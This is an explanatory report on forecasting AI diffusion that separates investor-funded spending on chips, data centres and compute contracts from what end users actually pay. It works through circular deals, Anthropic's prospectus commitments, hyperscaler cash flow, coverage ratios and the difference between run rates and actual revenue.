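# Telling investor-funded AI spending from real use when forecasting how AI spreads

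## Who pays for AI, and what it means for AI to spread

The diffusion of artificial intelligence (AI) is its spread into use by people and organisations, as distinct from what it can do. Forecasters often judge the speed of diffusion from sales, because chip makers and cloud companies publish their revenue every quarter, while nobody keeps a full count of who uses AI and for what. Those revenues grew very fast in 2026. But a company may buy AI chips or computing because its customers are paying for AI now, or because its investors expect customers to pay later, and the seller books the same revenue in both cases. A forecaster who counts all of that revenue as use will overestimate diffusion.

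A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and labs charge business customers by the token. Labs run their models largely on computers owned by others, mainly the hyperscalers, which are the few very large cloud computing companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres. The buyer pays upfront and earns the money back over years, if at all.

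### From the user to the chip factory

The end user is whoever uses the AI's output, such as a person with a chatbot subscription or an insurer whose staff use a chatbot to summarise claims. A household pays from its income, and a firm pays from an operating budget funded by its sales. The sums per head are still small. Azeem Azhar, founder of the research newsletter Exponential View, said in an interview on the Excess Returns podcast (*Full Transcript*) that the median American company on the payments platform Ramp was spending $11 per employee per month on AI. Ramp's 70,000 business customers tend to be keen on technology.

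Many users buy from an application company, such as the code editor Cursor, which builds a product around a model it does not own. The company pays a lab for tokens out of its subscription revenue or, when that falls short, out of venture capital, which is money from investors. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, an account of Exponential View's 2026 report, follows one payment down the chain. A customer pays Cursor $100, Cursor pays about $60 of it to Anthropic or OpenAI, and the lab pays about $30 of that to a cloud company. The three companies' revenues add up to about $190, although the customer paid $100. Totals for "AI spending" therefore depend heavily on where in the chain the spending is counted. In *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, Dubach compared three widely cited figures from 2025 that differed by a factor of 40 and judged none of them wrong.

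A frontier lab's largest cost is computing, and it has the widest choice of ways to pay: sales, new shares, loans, reserves from earlier fundraising, or money from its own suppliers. Amazon, for example, sells computing to Anthropic and has put $8.0 billion into the company through convertible notes (loans that turn into shares), according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which draws on Amazon's filings. This is circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer that then buys from the supplier.

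The share of an AI company's costs that investors cover can change within a year. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, estimates that Anthropic took in about $4.5 billion and spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, so investors covered more than half of its costs. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), which analyzes the prospectus for the company's share sale, reports revenue of $11.6 billion against $5.6 billion of computing costs in the second quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. On those figures, Anthropic's customers were paying for its current computing. They may not cover its future computing, though. Tully counts $630 billion of computing contracts, 70% of which the company cannot cancel, while Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the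 hook for billions in compute*, notes that its customers can leave at any time.

Cloud companies buy the chips and fill the data centres. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together put more than $210 billion into capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They can draw on cloud sales and on profits from older businesses such as advertising, shopping and office software, but for most of them that is no longer enough. In that quarter, free cash flow (the cash a company's operations bring in, less its capital expenditure) was about minus $33.5 billion for Amazon, minus $9.1 billion for Google's parent Alphabet, minus $2.1 billion for Meta and plus $18.6 billion for Microsoft, according to 王's Chinese-language news report *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026). AI does not explain all of the shortfalls (Alphabet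 also paid a $5.2 billion EU fine), but these companies have to cover them with money from reserves, lenders or shareholders. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that Google had announced a plan to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout. The smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, such as CoreWeave, fund themselves mainly with debt.

The next link is usually the chip maker Nvidia, which can easily pay its own suppliers from sales. It reported $115.8 billion of revenue for the quarter announced in November 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Of the data-centre revenue, $60.1 billion came from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from other AI clouds, industry and enterprises, with the latter figure nearly triple that of a year before, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia designs chips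 but relies on other companies to make them, chiefly the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and it has promised its suppliers $390 billion in future purchases. TSMC pays for new factories from its sales to chip designers or by borrowing. In an older essay, *The AI Supply Chain Tug of War*, the venture investor Cahn expects TSMC to build less than its customers ask for, since it would be left with the factories if demand fell.

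In the first quarter of 2026, customers paid $30 billion for generative AI, while Nvidia received $81.6 billion and other chip designers about $15 billion, according to DeLong's *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*. The designers paid TSMC $22 billion. Chip designers thus received more than three dollars for every dollar customers paid, so most of what they received that quarter came from somewhere other than that quarter's customers. This doesn't prove that spending was excessive, because chips bring in revenue over several years and some of these chips do other work, such as choosing which advertisements people see.

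### Two kinds of demand and a test

End-user-driven demand comes from buyers who use the AI's output and pay for it from their own income or operating budget. Investment-driven demand comes from buyers who pay with raised capital, loans, supplier credit or reserves because they expect later sales. Investment-driven demand is legitimate, and railways and power stations were built that way. *The Two AI Stories* (2025), published on a CFA Institute blog for investment professionals, argues that the danger begins when supplier- or investor-driven demand exceeds what end users will keep paying.

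The way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a purchase would continue if outside capital stopped. Outside capital has to include everything in the definition of investment-driven demand, including reserves. Otherwise Anthropic, which has $131 billion in hand, could keep buying for years on its investors' money, and those purchases would count as real use. The profits that Google diverts from advertising into data centres also count as reserves, because they are a bet on later AI sales. Often only part of the spending would continue. A cloud company without outside capital, for example, would still buy some chips, at whatever pace its AI customers' payments allowed.

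Four cases are awkward, and they come up often in the data.

When a start-up funded by venture capital buys model access for its product, the lab records a sale. Only the part covered by the start-up's own customers is driven by end users. If they pay $40 for a service that costs $60 in tokens, investors supply the other $20. Without that money, the start-up would have to raise its price or limit use. Cursor did something similar in mid-2025. After Anthropic changed its terms for large buyers, Cursor cut back what its users could do and introduced a $200-a-month subscription, according to Where's Your Ed At's *AI Is A Money Trap*, written by a persistent critic of the industry.

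An established company pays for AI experiments out of its own income, so this spending would survive a halt in outside capital and counts as end-user-driven. Whether the spending would survive the company's next budget round is less clear. DeLong thinks nobody knows whether users are paying because they find AI useful or because they want the skills ready for later models. The market research firm IDC (2026) found that few organisations report measurable financial results from their AI projects, even where individual workers get more done. A forecaster should treat this spending as real, but as more likely to end than spending on a subscription that staff use every day.

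Free users buy nothing, so a forecaster has to look at who pays for their computing. If paying subscribers or advertisers cover it, the service can go on as it is. If investors cover it, the use is real today but the spending behind it is investment-driven. Free users may value the service a good deal. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), estimated that American consumers get $172 billion a year in benefit beyond anything they pay, while most of the tools remain free or nearly so. Such estimates come from asking people how much money they would want to give up AI for a month. Someone who would want $50 might still refuse to pay $50 to keep it, so the $172 billion is a poor guide to what would happen if the free service ended.

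A lab's use of its own models involves no purchase either, only a larger computing bill. The part that serves today's paying customers passes the test to the extent that their payments cover it. Using a model to help build the next one fails, because the lab is spending ahead of sales. Some careful estimates of demand have the same problem. Azhar's total for generative AI, $110 billion in the year to June 2026 outside China, avoids double counting but includes the labs' purchases of training capacity, much of which investors may have paid for. The total is therefore an upper limit on what end users paid in the market it covers.

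### Capacity, use and benefit

People discussing AI spending often confuse the capacity that companies have built, the use that people make of it, and the benefit they gain. Chip sales come before all three, since chips must be installed before they add capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 suppliers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a standard chip a few years ago. The equivalent of 12 to 16 million H100s was probably running, depending on whether installation took two quarters or one. Even a running chip may be training a model that customers can't use yet.

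The benefit of AI is harder to observe than its use and tends to come later. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT in firms, describes adoption as "only the beginning of deployment", because firms then have to find uses, make the other investments the tool requires, and reorganise work until the results are reliable. Firms can therefore be making real use of AI even if the measured benefit in 2026 is low. Low benefit is still a reason to doubt that all of that use will last, especially in firms that have had the tools for years rather than those that bought them recently.

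AI use depends on both the adoption rate, which is the share of firms or people who use AI at all, and the intensity of use, which is how much they use it. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, 18% of American firms used AI in some business function around the turn of 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three functions or fewer. The expected adoption rate six months later was 22%, about a fifth higher. Over roughly the same months, Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than doubled, from about $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion. Firms newly adopting AI could hardly account for that growth alone. Tully's figures point to heavier spending by customers, since the number of enterprises paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900 in the 2026 prospectus.

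Token counts exaggerate the difference. Business Engineer puts a conversation about code with several turns at about 3,400 tokens, and a coding task that an AI agent carries out by itself at about 4.2 million. One programmer who switches from chatting to delegating to an agent can add as many tokens as a thousand new chat users, without changing the adoption rate.

### Two different forecasts

A capability timeline is an estimate of when AI will be able to do a specified task, such as preparing a company's accounts without help. A diffusion forecast is an estimate of how many people or firms will use AI for that task, and how much, by a given date. The two require different measurements. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) measured adoption by matching public records of chatbot conversations to a list of occupational tasks,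 and capability by giving a model test tasks from nine occupations. The model generally got the broad workflow right but often got details wrong, such as which software tool to call, and the conversation records could not have shown this.

People disagree about how far apart the two dates are. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes two camps. One expects rapid diffusion, citing ChatGPT's 100 million users within two months. The other expects regulation, liability and the slow work of reorganising companies to slow AI's spread however capable it becomes, and considers sign-ups the wrong measure. The Census Bureau figures support the slower camp on depth of use, since most adopting firms used AI in only a few parts of the business, but they give little indication of how long that will last.

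The same news can change a capability timeline and a diffusion forecast by different amounts, because they predict different things. If Nvidia's sales doubled, that would matter for the capability timeline, since Epoch AI considers growth in computing the main physical driver of progress at the frontier. But the timeline should change by less than the doubling alone would suggest, because the five best-equipped developers probably had less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The sales would matter much less for a forecast of how many accountants will use AI next year, because accountants are not the ones buying the chips. If a survey found that twice as many accounting firms reported using AI, the diffusion forecast would rise a good deal, but the capability timeline would hardly change, since the firms may be adopting a model that is already a year old.

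You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, note that revenue pays for computing, which yields better models, which bring in more revenue. They also expect that if models stopped improving tomorrow, revenue would keep rising for a while as more people adopted the existing ones. They leave open whether each new level of capability starts its own diffusion curve or demand for AI in general levels off, and the size of any long-range forecast depends heavily on which happens.

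## Tracing the money behind chips and data centres

Chip sales and data-centre spending are the AI figures least directly tied to use. They depend on what several companies along the supply chain expect users to want, sometimes years ahead. They are therefore better evidence of how much computing capacity will exist, and who will owe money for it, than of how much people use AI.

### Chip sales, capital expenditure and backlogs

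Capital expenditure reflects what managers expected when they placed their orders, some time before the bills arrived. For the big cloud companies, it also includes warehouses, offices and the machines that run search and advertising. It can keep rising for several quarters after customers lose interest, because companies are reluctant to abandon half-built data centres.

Chip sales are a narrower measure. NVIDIA reported that data-centre revenue in its latest quarter was 110% higher than a year earlier, and it expects total revenue of about $130 billion next quarter. That would be 12% more than in the latest quarter, but secwatch.observer points out that the next quarter has an extra week, so weekly revenue would grow by about 4%.

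Published growth rates imply that the share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue from smaller AI clouds, industry and enterprises rose from about 31% to 44% in a year. Since the smaller clouds rely mainly on debt, a growing part of Nvidia's sales probably depends on lenders, although this group also includes ordinary companies that buy chips for their own use.

A backlog is the part of a seller's signed contracts that it has yet to deliver. The seller will collect that money only if its customers can pay. Microsoft reported a backlog of $625 billion in January 2026, and OpenAI accounted for about 45% of it, so nearly half depended on what one lab could earn or raise. A computing commitment is the same promise from the buyer's side, so adding Anthropic's commitments to its cloud suppliers' backlogs counts the same money twice.

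Nvidia's own commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter. The increase shows how confident the company is, but it is not direct evidence about users. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports $540 billion in total commitments to suppliers and customers. If both figures use the same definitions, Nvidia has committed about $150 billion to its customers. That amount deserves more attention than the larger commitments to suppliers, because a chip maker that commits money to its buyers may be helping to finance its own sales.

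Dollar figures combine price and quantity, so a physical measure is also useful. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months, compared with roughly sixfold a year in 2023. These rates are for new capacity, not the total in operation. Growth may have slowed further since, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and there may simply have been a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

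The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* describes how Epoch AI estimates the total. Epoch collects sales data for chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, using financial reports and analysts' estimates where companies don't publish unit sales, and converts the chips into Nvidia H100 equivalents based on performance. Its January 2026 release put the total above 15 million, but Epoch later gave about 20 million for the end of 2025. Different cut-off dates may explain some of the gap. Even so, the growth rate is probably safer to use than the total.

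Computing capacity sets only a loose limit on use. Use can grow faster than capacity if models start to need less computing per task, or more slowly if labs use the new chips for training. Anthropic's accounts show how large the second effect can be. Kahn reports that serving tokens to customers cost the company $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, while its computing bill for the second quarter alone was $5.6 billion. Most of its computing therefore went to something other than serving paying customers.

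### A circular deal, step by step

Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab in return for shares. The lab's customers pay it $4 billion that year. The lab rents $12 billion of computing from a cloud company, which buys $7 billion of chips from the chip maker.

| Company | Money in | Money out | Sales it reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lab | $10 billion from the chip maker, $4 billion from customers | $12 billion to the cloud company | $4 billion |
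| Cloud company | $12 billion from the lab | $7 billion to the chip maker | $12 billion |
| Chip maker | $7 billion from the cloud company | $10 billion to the lab | $7 billion |

Reported sales total $23 billion, of which end users paid $4 billion. Nobody has done anything improper, since each seller delivered what it sold. The lab has $2 billion left for staff and reserves, and the cloud company has $5 billion for electricity, buildings and profit. The chip maker has paid out $3 billion more than it took in, even before the cost of making the chips. Its accounts still show $7 billion of sales, with the $10 billion it invested recorded as an asset rather than an expense.

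Removing the $10 billion leaves the part that users support. The lab can then spend at most its customers' $4 billion on computing. If the cloud company still spends seven-twelfths of its revenue on chips, it buys $2.3 billion of them. Total sales fall from $23 billion to $10.3 billion, and the chip maker loses two-thirds of its sales.

But if a pension fund had invested the $10 billion instead, the lab would have rented the same computing, the cloud company would have bought the same chips, and reported sales would still have been $23 billion against $4 billion from users. The gap comes from investors paying for computing ahead of customers, and it is the same size whether or not the investor also sells chips. However, the chip maker's investment is weaker evidence that the lab will do well. A pension fund gains only if the lab does well, while the chip maker gets a sale at once and so may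 put in money that an outsider would have refused. If the lab fails, the chip maker also loses a large customer and its investment at the same time.

### The deals between labs and their suppliers

*Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (Smith, 2025) reviews the deals that had started the debate by October 2025. The best known was Nvidia's agreement to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which committed to filling data centres with millions of Nvidia chips. The agreement was a letter of intent, under which Nvidia would pay in stages as the data centres opened. When OpenAI raised money in February 2026, Nvidia's share was $30 billion. A forecaster who had counted on the full $100 billion would have overestimated Nvidia's investment by $70 billion.

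AMD, Nvidia's rival, offered OpenAI shares instead of cash. OpenAI agreed to deploy tens of billions of dollars' worth of AMD chips and received the right to buy up to a tenth of AMD for almost nothing, in stages that depend on how many chips it installs. OpenAI also signed a $300 billion contract with Oracle. Oracle is spending billions on Nvidia chips to fulfil the contract, but it can collect only what OpenAI earns or raises.

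CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, gave OpenAI $350 million of its shares, and OpenAI later raised its contracts with CoreWeave to as much as $22.4 billion. Nvidia agreed to buy up to $6.3 billion of CoreWeave's capacity if other customers do not take it. This guarantee makes lenders more willing to fund CoreWeave's next purchase of Nvidia chips. It costs Nvidia little while demand is strong, but Nvidia would have to pay if demand weakened.

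Anthropic has similar arrangements, and its share sale made many of the terms public. In the one closest to the worked example, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic committed $30 billion to Microsoft's cloud (*Anthropic IPO Preview*, 2026). Microsoft in turn is a large buyer of Nvidia chips. *Meet the father of Claude* (inter.capital) gives the terms of Amazon's April 2026 deal, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum amounts Anthropic owes its three main cloud providers. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes the conditions attached to the rest.

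| Supplier | What Anthropic has promised | What the supplier has put in | How firm it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | A significant investment | Anthropic owes the minimum whether or not it uses the capacity |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | $8 billion, then $5 billion more, with up to $20 billion to follow | The minimum is firm; the $20 billion depends on milestones |
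| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Up to $5 billion | The minimum is firm |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion through 2029 | None reported | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Lambda | $34.9 billion of a larger contract | None reported | This part ends if Lambda fails to secure its building lease |
| Nscale | Part of the same group of cloud deals | None reported | Nscale need only make its best efforts to find financing |

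Even the firm minimums are paid only as the cloud providers deliver the capacity. Forlini (2026) adds in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Amazon, Google and Microsoft also buy Anthropic's models for their own use, so some money goes from them to Anthropic.

The SpaceX deal shows how misleading a headline total can be. Willison (2026) quotes a passage of SpaceX's filing in which the company expected $1.25 billion a month from Anthropic through May 2029. By October the figure had grown to $3.1 billion a month, according to *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026). But both agreements have notice dates in early 2027 that would allow them to end by late May. In that case, the payments that neither side can avoid come to about $20 billion, a sixth of the $120.5 billion. The remaining five-sixths matters a lot to SpaceX, because an unnamed "Customer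 B" supplied 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, and Bloomberg has reported that Customer B is Anthropic.

### Reading Anthropic's commitments

Press reports in late 2026 gave at least five totals for what Anthropic owes for computing.

In October, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, used a draft of Anthropic's prospectus to put the company's computing commitments at up to $750 billion, including as much as $150 billion of deals still under negotiation. Forlini counted $542 billion to $567 billion in the version that Anthropic published on October 26, adding $417 billion of contracts that start in 2026 or 2027 to $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases separately from the chip leases, for a total of as much as $750 billion. The investor Tomasz Tunguz, whom Fried quotes, used $637 billion, close to the $630 billion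 in Tully's analysis. A week later, Anthropic amended the prospectus, raising the total to $895.4 billion. The increase may reflect both new contracts and a wider definition that includes every kind of purchase commitment and lease.

None of these numbers is right for a forecast of the next two or three years. The amended filing is the most useful source because Anthropic split the total by firmness and by date. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance or a building, or is subject to termination rights. The remaining $682 billion or so is firmer. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) notes that the company expects to incur nearly half of the total before the end of 2030. In the year to September 2027, Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion, of which only $4.3 billion is in the conditional group.

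Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion at a yearly rate, slightly less than the $69.8 billion in contracted payments due. But its sales are still growing, and Cape Fear Advisors worked out two paths for the next four quarters. If growth keeps slowing as it did in the third quarter, revenue comes to $81.7 billion, which covers the payments but leaves only about $12 billion for salaries and everything else. If growth holds at the third quarter's pace, revenue comes to $193.6 billion, which easily covers the payments. Anthropic would owe more than $69.8 billion if it kept the SpaceX capacity past the notice dates.

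At the end of June 2026, Anthropic's customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, roughly an eightieth of what Anthropic has promised its suppliers. Anthropic's commitments to suppliers therefore reflect what its managers expect people to buy and what lenders and shareholders are willing to back.

### Operating cash and outside money

The big cloud companies still pay for most of their building themselves. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had a combined free cash flow of about minus $26 billion and capital expenditure of more than $210 billion. Cash from operations therefore covered roughly seven-eighths of the spending, and reserves, lenders or shareholders covered the rest. The share is approximate because companies count leased equipment differently, and it leaves out dividends and share buybacks. A June 2026 item in Epoch AI's *AI data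 centers* had projected that capital expenditure at these four companies and Oracle would exceed operating cash in that quarter, as it did for the four without Oracle.

The seven-eighths figure measures financial safety, not how much AI people use. Most of the operating cash comes from older businesses, so the construction it pays for is still investment-driven demand. A hyperscaler that pays cash is less likely to go bankrupt than one that borrows, but its customers may not be using any more AI than the borrower's customers.

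Outside the largest companies, the share of borrowed money is much higher. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025 cited industry estimates of more than $5 trillion in AI infrastructure spending over five years. The Bank expected about half to come from outside the companies, mostly as debt. Anthropic has warned investors that some of its computing suppliers depend on outside finance, and that capacity may arrive late, at a higher price or not at all if they lose that finance. In October Elon Musk wrote that lenders had almost stopped funding companies whose revenue comes only from AI data centres. Musk runs SpaceX, which competes with those companies for Anthropic's business, so a forecaster should look for loan data before relying on his claim.

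Suppliers also lend to AI labs. Forlini lists $42 billion from the chip designer Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon as potential financing for Anthropic's own data-centre programme. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported $36 billion debt deal to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, though as of June nobody had confirmed that it had closed. Under such a lease, the debt may never appear as a loan on the lab's balance sheet, so a forecaster would need to look for it in the notes on leases and commitments.

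The public has now put in money as well. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had closed the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. The roughly $93.5 billion raised is more than all the payments Anthropic has contracted to make in the year to September 2027. Anthropic can therefore keep renting computing power for some time even if sales to customers disappoint, so a fall in use will be slow to show up in its orders.

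### The coverage ratio and the break-even

A coverage ratio is end-user revenue divided by the yearly cost of the computing it has to pay for. The numerator is what users spend in a year. For the denominator, spread the outlay over the useful life of the equipment and add the return that investors require:

yearly cost = outlay ÷ useful life + outlay × required return

If $100 billion of chips last five years and investors want a return of 10% a year, the annual cost is $20 billion to recover the outlay plus $10 billion for the return, or $30 billion. This slightly overstates the cost because it charges the return on the full outlay even after buyers have recovered part of it. Level repayments, like those on a mortgage, would come to about $26 billion a year.

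The next table applies the simple formula to Nvidia's annualised data-centre sales, about $430 billion at the latest quarter's pace. For revenue, it uses Azhar's figure of $110 billion for generative AI in the year to June 2026.

| Useful life | Yearly cost of $100 billion of chips | Yearly cost of $430 billion of chips | Coverage ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | $43 billion | $187 billion | 0.59 |
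| 4 years | $35 billion | $151 billion | 0.73 |
| 5 years | $30 billion | $129 billion | 0.85 |
| 6 years | $27 billion | $115 billion | 0.96 |

Going from six years to three raises the yearly cost by more than 60%.

A ratio of 1 is also not enough, because users' payments must cover other costs besides chips. By its own figures, Anthropic spent 58 cents on computing and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter, up from 48 cents in the second, and made a small operating loss. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, attributes that loss mainly to expensive short-term computing, along with $2 billion of non-cash charges for an employee donation programme. The ratio therefore fell from 2.1 to 1.7, which was roughly break-even for a lab that sells directly. The ratio has to be higher when an application company such as Cursor stands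 between the lab and the user. In the example of the $100 payment to Cursor, only $30 reached the cloud company, which means a ratio above 3.

At 1.7 and a five-year life, users would have to pay about $220 billion a year to support one year's worth of Nvidia chips, twice Azhar's total. In some ways this comparison makes the gap look too large. Chips sold in late 2026 will bring in most of their revenue in 2027 and later, and spending is growing fast, with Anthropic's revenue up 47% in the third quarter. Some of the chips are also used to choose advertisements, and the $110 billion excludes that income. In other ways the comparison makes the gap look too small. It leaves out electricity, buildings, the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves and everything the industry bought in earlier years, while the $110 billion includes training capacity that investors paid for. On balance,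 users were probably paying for half or less of what the build-out costs. Chip sales in late 2026 make sense if one already expects user spending to double within a year or so, so they are not independent evidence that it will.

Published versions of the calculation differ mainly in which costs they include. The best known comes from Cahn, who set it out in 2023 and updated it in *AI's $600B Question* (2024). Cahn took Nvidia's yearly sales, then $150 billion, and doubled them because chips are only about half the cost of running a data centre. Cahn then doubled the total again to allow the companies that rent the chips a 50% gross margin. This gave $600 billion as the revenue needed to pay back one year's chips over their lifetime. The same steps applied to $430 billion give about $1.7 trillion, or $344 billion a year over five years. This yearly figure is higher than the $220 billion above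 because Cahn includes running costs and a larger margin.

JPMorgan's analysts started from a required return instead. In November 2025 they estimated that earning 10% on the industry's planned investment through 2030 would take about $650 billion of extra revenue every year in perpetuity, or nearly $35 a month from every iPhone user. Bain & Company assumed that cloud companies can sustainably invest about a quarter of their revenue, so $500 billion a year of capital expenditure would require $2 trillion of revenue in 2030. It expected the industry to fall $800 billion short. The three estimates are not comparable, since Cahn's covers a single year's chips, JPMorgan's several years of building and Bain's the whole cloud business. But all three show a large gap between current revenue and what the spending requires.

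The most disputed assumption is how long chips last. The large cloud companies generally write off their servers over five or six years. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that two or three years is more realistic, and that the longer schedules would understate costs by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. That month Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, replied in effect that chips the company had shipped six years earlier were still running at full capacity. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had earlier joked that once the new generation of chips shipped in volume, you couldn't give the previous one away.

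Both can be right, because an old chip still works but uses more electricity per token than a new one, so it earns money only while computing is scarce. Its useful life depends on how much AI people use. If use grows quickly, owners can keep old chips busy for six years. If use stalls, revenue falls and the chips lose their value early, both of which lower the coverage ratio. A forecaster should therefore not combine a pessimistic path for use with a six-year chip life.

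### What circular deals imply about use

Critics of the deals make two separate complaints. The first is that the deals make the industry's sales look larger than they are. Paul Krugman, whom Smith quotes, thinks some of the apparent revenue is the same money circulating, and considers this a warning sign given how fast capacity is expanding. The second is that spending has outpaced what customers pay, however the deals are structured. Ed Zitron, who writes Where's Your Ed At, calculated in July 2025 that five technology companies would spend about $560 billion in two years for about $35 billion of AI revenue. This comparison overstates the gap because the equipment lasts for years. But with a five-year life and a 10% return, the yearly cost is still $168 billion, and the ratio of revenue to cost is only about 0.2. Zitron's point therefore held, though it has since weakened because revenue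 has grown several-fold.

Nvidia told analysts in November 2025 that its investments amounted to a small share of its revenue and that the companies it backs raise most of their money from others. Huang also argues that much of the demand for Nvidia's chips would exist without the labs, since search, advertising and data processing are moving to them too. The latest quarterly sales figures partly fit that argument, as hyperscalers bought more than half of Nvidia's data-centre products and could pay for most of them with cash from their operations. The argument is weaker for the remaining sales.

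Smith distinguishes round-tripping from vendor financing. In round-tripping, two start-ups secretly agree to buy advertising from each other, and both report sales although neither has gained anything. Doing this in secret is illegal. In vendor financing, a supplier funds a customer that wants the goods and uses them, as when a lab uses an investment from Nvidia to rent computing and then sells tokens. The announced AI deals are vendor financing, since chips and computing change hands and the parties publish at least an outline of each deal. The revenue is real, but it lasts only if the supplier keeps paying or the customer's own sales grow enough to cover its purchases.

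The US Securities and Exchange Commission has also opened an inquiry into Nvidia's accounts. The inquiry is at an early stage and may lead to no charges, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. Estrada (2026), in *With Jensen Huang back as CEO*, reports that the questions have continued after Huang's brief departure from the company. Nobody has publicly established what the inquiry is about, so it is not yet a reason to discount Nvidia's sales figures.

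Circular deals give a diffusion forecast little evidence either way about end use, because they are about as likely when end use is weak as when it is strong (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Strong demand would leave labs needing more computing than their current sales could pay for, and suppliers with spare cash would be willing to fund them. Suppliers would also fund labs if demand were weak, to keep their own sales up. The deals do help a forecaster identify which sales figures to discount and which companies would fail together.

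The price of computing separates the two cases somewhat better. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026 and reported that it "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its long contracts. In a glut, buyers who needed capacity at short notice would expect a discount. The premium is good evidence that computing was scarce in the autumn of 2026, but weaker evidence that end users caused the scarcity, because labs also use investors' money to bid for the same chips to train their next models.

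## Reading the revenue figures of AI companies

Customers' payments to AI labs are better evidence of use than chip orders, because most of those customers want the output now. But headline revenue is rarely what end users paid over a year. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic usually project a year's sales from a much shorter period. The two companies also count sales through cloud companies differently, and some of their customers pay with investors' money.

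### Run rates

A run rate is recent revenue, often one month's, scaled up to a year. A company that sold $5 billion last month has a run rate of $60 billion, even if it sold only $25 billion in the past twelve months. The gap is much wider for a fast-growing lab than for a business with steady revenue. The table shows four measures of Anthropic's revenue, taken or calculated from *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra.

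| Measure | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Sales in 2025 | $4.6 billion |
| Sales in the year to September 2026 | $35.3 billion |
| Sales in the third quarter of 2026, times four | $67.8 billion |
| Run rate at the end of October 2026 (Sacra's estimate) | $80 billion |

A forecaster who wants to know what customers paid over a year should use the $35.3 billion figure. The two larger figures show the rate at which customers were paying by the autumn, and they are accurate only as long as that rate lasts.

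Anthropic's run rates can be checked against the sales it now files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Press reports put the run rate at $65 billion at the end of July. If it then rose to $80 billion by the end of October, it would have been about $67 billion in the middle of the third quarter. The filed sales for that quarter work out at $67.8 billion a year, so the July figure was sound.

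OpenAI is still private, so outsiders can't make the same check. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company declined to explain its calculation. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI adds the money from active subscriptions to a forecast of customers' usage over a year, based on recent data.

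News reports also call these figures "annual recurring revenue," a term that suits subscriptions better than usage fees. Anthropic earned 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from customers who pay by use. At the end of September, its customers had contracted for $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than two and a half months of sales at the third-quarter pace.

### How $70 billion became $50 billion

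On September 29, 2026, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gave a figure of $50 billion. The higher figure was gross revenue, which counts everything customers pay, while the lower one was net revenue, which excludes the share that goes to sales partners.

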